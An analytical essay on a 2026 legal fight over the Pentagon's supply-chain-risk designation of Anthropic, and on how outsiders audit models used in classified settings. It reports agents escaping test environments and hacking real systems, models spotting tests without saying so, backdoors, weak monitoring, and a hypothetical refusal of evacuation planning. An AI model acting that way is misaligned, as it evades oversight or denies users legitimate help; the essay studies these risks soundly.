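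Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who oversees research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the outcome. The law requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six letters to congressional committees.

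For the retaliation finding, Anthropic had to show under the First Amendment that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from the government. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. But Anthropic's usage limits had been in place for two years without the Pentagon recording any supply-chain concern.

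The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. This is a serious argument, because Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Dario Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to the contract. But a customer that only wanted different terms could have stopped buying, without keeping contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic or having the federal housing finance regulator drop Claude.

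The government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, made the security argument harder to believe. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

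By then, the government said it feared that Anthropic would tamper with a future version, and Mythos was a new model. That would have weakened the government's case if it had argued that an agency can test a cybersecurity tool more cautiously than a model that troops rely on in combat.

Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and barred most of the agencies from carrying out the wider ban. The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

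### Judge Katsas and the constrained model

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude, on past refusals of government requests, and on the dispute over an overseas operation. The opinion's summary of that support doesn't mention a back door or a kill switch.

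The opinion notes that Anthropic has disabled certain tasks in Claude, such as making biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also trains the model to follow broader principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, which are set out in a document it calls a constitution. Amodei has described the result as a model with an "identity, character, values, and personality". This training may reassure someone worried about misuse, because the model can recognize a harmful request that nobody anticipated, but it may also worry a commander, because nobody can list in advance everything the model will refuse.

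Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic shutting it down. Suppose a unit is using Claude to plan an evacuation during a chemical attack. Its software sends Claude a question about how a nerve agent would spread through a city in that night's wind, and the model declines because the question resembles one an attacker would ask. The refusal happens on the military's own server, and Anthropic doesn't know about it.

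The risk in this example comes entirely from how Anthropic trained the model, so Anthropic's evidence that it has no access doesn't address it. The lack of access makes the risk worse. Anthropic helped fix commercial Claude's refusals at the CDC once it learned of them. On a closed network, the evacuation planners would have to reword the question, use another model or wait for a new version.

This is a reasonable engineering concern, but it is less obviously a supply chain risk. Users can see when a model refuses, and the Pentagon can check for refusals before it installs the model.

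Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, too. At the oral argument in May, Katsas and Rao described the model in terms that fit any large language model. Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's own words support a different view of the threats the law was meant to address.

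The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy, but found that this hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement in 2025 despite the company's well-known views. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term. The majority called Hegseth's insults "pungent", but concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

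On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court denied both petitions.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

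Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the Pentagon's action, according to Reason. She therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the dissent argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That summary is almost certainly missing a "not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on the main statutory question.

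Her remarks at the oral argument suggest the same view. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's best efforts to show it, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". If malice is necessary, a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model openly and for safety reasons would not count.

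Henderson had also been on the panel that refused in April to suspend the designation. That decision came before the full arguments and depended partly on the harm each side might suffer in the meantime, so it was compatible with her later vote.

### Where the rulings conflict

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. It is hard to call a domestic company an "adversary" for insisting on contract terms, but section 4713 covers "any person". Section 4713 also uses "manipulate" where the other law uses "subvert", and "manipulate" can have a milder meaning. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks shapes the model's design in a way that denies some uses, so the broader wording gives the Pentagon a better case.

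Both definitions can also be read more narrowly. They begin with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Under that approach, "otherwise manipulate" would cover only hostile acts.

The First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an order against contractors, which look much more like punishment than the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. But she found the section 3252 designation retaliatory too, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the designation before the D.C. Circuit. The two courts considered much the same events but disagreed about their cause. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, while Lin thought the government had conceded that accepting the term would not have prevented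 the exclusion.

The two courts also described the overseas operation differently. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude. Lin described only an executive's comment to a software vendor, which fits better with Michael's view that the contract permitted the use. However, the courts did not have identical evidence, because Michael later submitted a declaration in Washington.

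The courts disagreed about whether due process requires the government to warn a supplier before excluding it. Lin held that the Pentagon should have warned Anthropic first, because the Pentagon had shown no urgency and Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of the technology. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough. Section 4713 expressly allows this in urgent cases, but Lin reasoned that obeying a statute doesn't always satisfy the Constitution.

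Neither ruling binds the other court. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take up the question.

### Claude's removal and the petition for rehearing

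On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, or by about September 1. The order also applied to defense contractors' work for the department.

Lin's injunction complicated this. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly still letting government employees and contractors use Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not been harmed, partly because its federal contracts were still in place.

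The Pentagon was moving away from Claude in any case. In September, Vincent reported that it was set to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said Claude had already been replaced. Sankar was in a good position to know about Palantir's own software, but copies of Claude may have remained elsewhere in the department.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude again.

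For now, the ruling also affects other companies. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go beyond what the D.C. Circuit approved, which concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain. But a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no Pentagon project depends on it. The technology trade group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

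### A defense that weakens the red lines

The evidence Anthropic used against the sabotage charge also showed that the company could not stop an agency from using Claude for mass surveillance, and Lin accepted both points.

Anthropic's red lines would have been more credible if it had kept a way to block forbidden requests on Claude Gov, but Michael could then have pointed to a real mechanism for interfering with an operation. A program that can block a request to profile 50,000 Americans could also block a request to plan a raid, and outsiders would find it difficult to prove that the developer would only use it for the first purpose.

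Training had seemed to avoid this problem, because trained refusals work on a closed network without giving the developer any control over the running model. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that wants to uphold a red line can face legal trouble over the model's refusals as well as over the contract clause.

OpenAI's agreement suggests that the ability to interfere is not decisive by itself. The Pentagon signed it even though OpenAI says it will run its own classifiers inside the classified network, which would give it far more control than Anthropic had. The department apparently tolerates technical safeguards from a supplier that doesn't claim a right to forbid lawful uses. But if those safeguards ever blocked an important operation, the government could use Katsas's reasoning against OpenAI.

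A developer could reduce the risk of surprises by giving the Pentagon a written list of the tasks its model should refuse, with test prompts for each. Officials could then plan around the refusals or decline to buy the model. The list would never be complete, because training produces tendencies rather than exact rules. It would also help anyone trying to get around a refusal, since the test prompts would show roughly where refusals begin.

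### Asking how a model is used

Lin wrote in her ruling that a technology vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or by "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. Under her reading, if a developer hears that its model was used in a raid and asks the integrator what the model did, the Pentagon can't treat the question as evidence of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is less reassuring for suppliers. The court counted the dispute over the overseas operation as a reason for the Pentagon's uncertainty about Claude, even though Anthropic had taken no step to stop the operation. Because that court has exclusive authority over section 4713 cases, the Pentagon can choose to act under that section, where asking questions is riskier for a supplier. Public advocacy may be safer than a private inquiry, since Katsas treated Amodei's essays as protected speech, whereas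 a question to a contractor about a live operation might look like a threat to withdraw support.

Developers still need to ask, because a closed network gives them few other ways to learn about misuse or malfunctions. They can lower the risk by agreeing on a procedure before delivery. A contract could require the integrator to report the number of refusals and high risk scores each month, along with any new category of use, without identifying an operation. It could also name a cleared official to answer questions about reliability. Anthropic would learn much less from a monthly count than from a candid conversation about the raid in Venezuela, but having agreed to routine reports in advance, the Pentagon would find it harder to describe one as an objection to a particular mission.

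## Published audits and system cards: what outside reviewers can check

A monthly report from an integrator might help a developer, but the public would probably never see it. Outsiders mostly rely on published documents. Developers usually release a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Some also publish longer risk reports and let outside groups review them. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times. Its reviewers have gained much more access to the company this year, but not to the classified networks where the government runs Claude.

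### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of July 15. One long section covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model itself behaves in ways its developer would consider wrong. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as low, a less favorable rating than it gave in February.

Three METR researchers thought this rating was probably right, mainly because they judged that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

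The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, so other readers can't judge them. The report's appendix on monitoring covers Claude's use inside Anthropic, where the company can keep whatever records it likes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

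The review covered classified use only indirectly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's close reading of the August report, lists eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, including by undermining decisions inside a major government. But the section concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and spends only about a page on all the others. METR's reviewers could not have learned from it how agencies use Claude on closed networks, because Anthropic doesn't know.

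The review also covered different risks from those that Anthropic's red lines cover. All eight dangers in the review begin with a model acting on its own initiative. If an analyst tells Claude to profile 50,000 residents of an American city and Claude obeys, the danger comes from the analyst. Claude's help might still count as misalignment under Anthropic's broad definition, which includes acting against Claude's constitution, but the project wouldn't fit any of the eight dangers.

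### Employee-level access

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an Anthropic employee, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. In October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

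Greater access has already led METR to disagree with Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

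Even an evaluator with the same access as an Anthropic employee can't read Pentagon prompts, because Anthropic's employees can't read them either. OpenAI might be different if its cleared researchers can see what happens on the classified network, but outside evaluators would still need their own clearances and the government's permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also compares Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. That period includes the first two weeks of the war on Iran, but METR studied AI agents that the companies used internally, not those they supplied to the military.

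### Anthropic's own test of Claude Gov

The most relevant published test is a short assessment of Claude Gov in Anthropic's own February 2026 risk report. Claude Gov was then a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a little extra training to reduce refusals in classified work. Anthropic had another Claude model act as an investigator, putting Claude Gov in a range of situations and seeing how it behaved. Technical limitations made the setup somewhat simpler than the one Anthropic was using for its newest commercial models.

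Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, including some that Anthropic hadn't meant to allow. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase and redacted part of the passage, saying this was to protect its intellectual property.

So Anthropic can't precisely control which refusals it relaxes. Training Claude Gov to discuss missile sites more freely could also make it more willing to compile files on private citizens. The published text doesn't show whether this happened, but it gives some reason to doubt that Claude Gov would refuse to profile the 50,000 residents.

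Anthropic did not treat the finding as a serious problem because this part of the report was about whether a model might deceive people or sabotage their work, and Anthropic found little or no change on those measures. METR (2026) also reviewed the February report, but covered the section on automated research instead.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic acknowledges its "limited visibility into government use", which made it harder to design realistic tests for backdoors. These are hidden behaviors that an adversary plants in a model and that appear only under certain conditions. Anthropic was worried about backdoors, but thought the people operating the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing dangerous behavior.

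It also based its reassurance partly on the idea that governments adopt new technology cautiously. It said its argument would need to be reconsidered if a major government came to rely on a language model so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. On February 28 the military attacked Iran with Claude built into its targeting software. Whether that was heavy reliance depends on how much weight officers gave Claude's output, which Anthropic couldn't see.

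### Why commercial results may not carry over

OpenAI and Google also publish system cards for their main models, but neither appears to have published a comparable test of a version it supplies for classified work. Readers therefore have to guess from the commercial results, which is reasonable for some abilities. A model that writes good code on the public service will probably write good code on a closed network, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about Claude Gov's capabilities.

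Refusals carry over much less well, since the developer deliberately changed them. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus that it trains to refuse very little, mainly for safety research. This model rarely refused even when its standing instructions told it to. Anthropic changed Claude Gov far less, but the result suggests that an integrator may not be able to restore a red line by adding a sentence to the instructions.

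The government's version may also have different tools and data. If someone asks a public chatbot to identify everyone who attended a protest, it can usually only explain how. The same model might produce the list if it were connected to a database of phone locations. A tester could invent a small database, but the model might then detect that the situation is artificial and behave better than it would with real records. Anthropic found that Claude Gov mentioned signs of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspected this was because models tend to talk about being tested when they refuse, so Claude Gov may detect tests about as often without saying so.

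The users also differ. Testers of a commercial model often pose as criminals or curious amateurs, whereas a cleared analyst has a plausible reason to ask about almost anything.

### What developers disclose about enforcement

System cards mostly describe the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how openly they discuss their other practices, including how they enforce their usage policies. Companies earn a point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclose adequate information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed many of the indicators, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

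| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The other four companies in the Pentagon's May announcement (Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection) were not among the 13. Anthropic did not submit a report on its own practices in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

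Five indicators in the first two editions covered which users and uses a developer allows, how it enforces its usage policy, whether it explains enforcement decisions, and how users can appeal. Wan and colleagues write that several companies clarified in 2024 how they enforce their policies. The 2025 edition added indicators on monitoring and usage data, and the researchers found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release.

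These scores measure disclosure, so a developer could get the highest score for describing an enforcement system that doesn't operate on classified networks. For example, readers can't learn anything about Claude Gov from Anthropic's count of banned accounts.

### Testing a model and checking its use

A test before deployment can only estimate what the model would do if someone tried to cross a red line. It can't detect an actual violation, because nobody has used the model yet. Suppose testers describe the project to profile 50,000 residents and the model refuses 95% of the time. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 40 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

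| Check | What the reviewer needs | What it could reveal about the 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the commercial model | An ordinary account | Whether a different version refuses an open request |
| Test of the government model | A copy of that version | Whether the right version refuses an open request |
| Test of the finished application | The integrator's software and realistic data | Whether the system could produce the profiles |
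| Review of prompts and logs | Access to the classified network | Whether someone had produced them |

Only the last check could detect the breach itself, and it might not take much work. Suppose an agency's users send 30 million prompts in a month, including one for each of the 50,000 residents. An auditor who read 3,000 prompts chosen at random would expect to find about five from the project, and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. Five nearly identical requests to score private individuals should lead the auditor to ask questions. The auditor would be much more likely to miss a small project, though a small project might not be mass surveillance.

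For the red line on autonomous weapons, the auditor would need the targeting system's records too.

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had missed these cases when they happened, but it could find them later because it had kept the transcripts.

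Safeguards can also stay off for a long time without outsiders knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. If the risk monitor on Claude Gov stopped working, Anthropic would have to hear about it from the government or an integrator.

An outside auditor who found a breach might not be able to end it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that with most AI developers, outsiders can ask questions, issue warnings or publish their findings, but can't stop anything. On a classified network, an auditor might not even be free to publish.

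### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. It has no general exemption for models sold to the military. But it mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

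Mass surveillance doesn't fit this definition, however many people it affects. An autonomous weapon that killed 60 civilians might, because the law also covers a model that acts without meaningful oversight in a way that would be murder if a human did it. But the definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The state would then face the same problem as a developer with an "any lawful use" contract, since the lawyers who decide what is lawful mostly work for the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

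A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A little extra training to reduce refusals may or may not count as a substantial modification. Even if it does, the report only has to describe "generally applicable" restrictions on use, and a developer could argue that terms negotiated with the Pentagon don't apply generally. The developer is also allowed to redact information to protect national security.

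New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Lawmakers amended the act to follow California's closely, so it probably leaves much the same gaps. The shorter deadline wouldn't help if the developer never learned of the incident.

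### Early access for the government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not require a license. Government testers could use the time to look for dangerous abilities or for the unexpected refusals that worried the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude, so for classified work the order mainly gives officials earlier access.

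The order does not give developers comparable access to how the government uses their models. One argument for this difference is that a government has to keep military operations secret, while a company usually has less at stake in keeping an unreleased model private. But early access lets officials examine only the model, while a red line limits what officials do with it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public may not learn what the testers find either.
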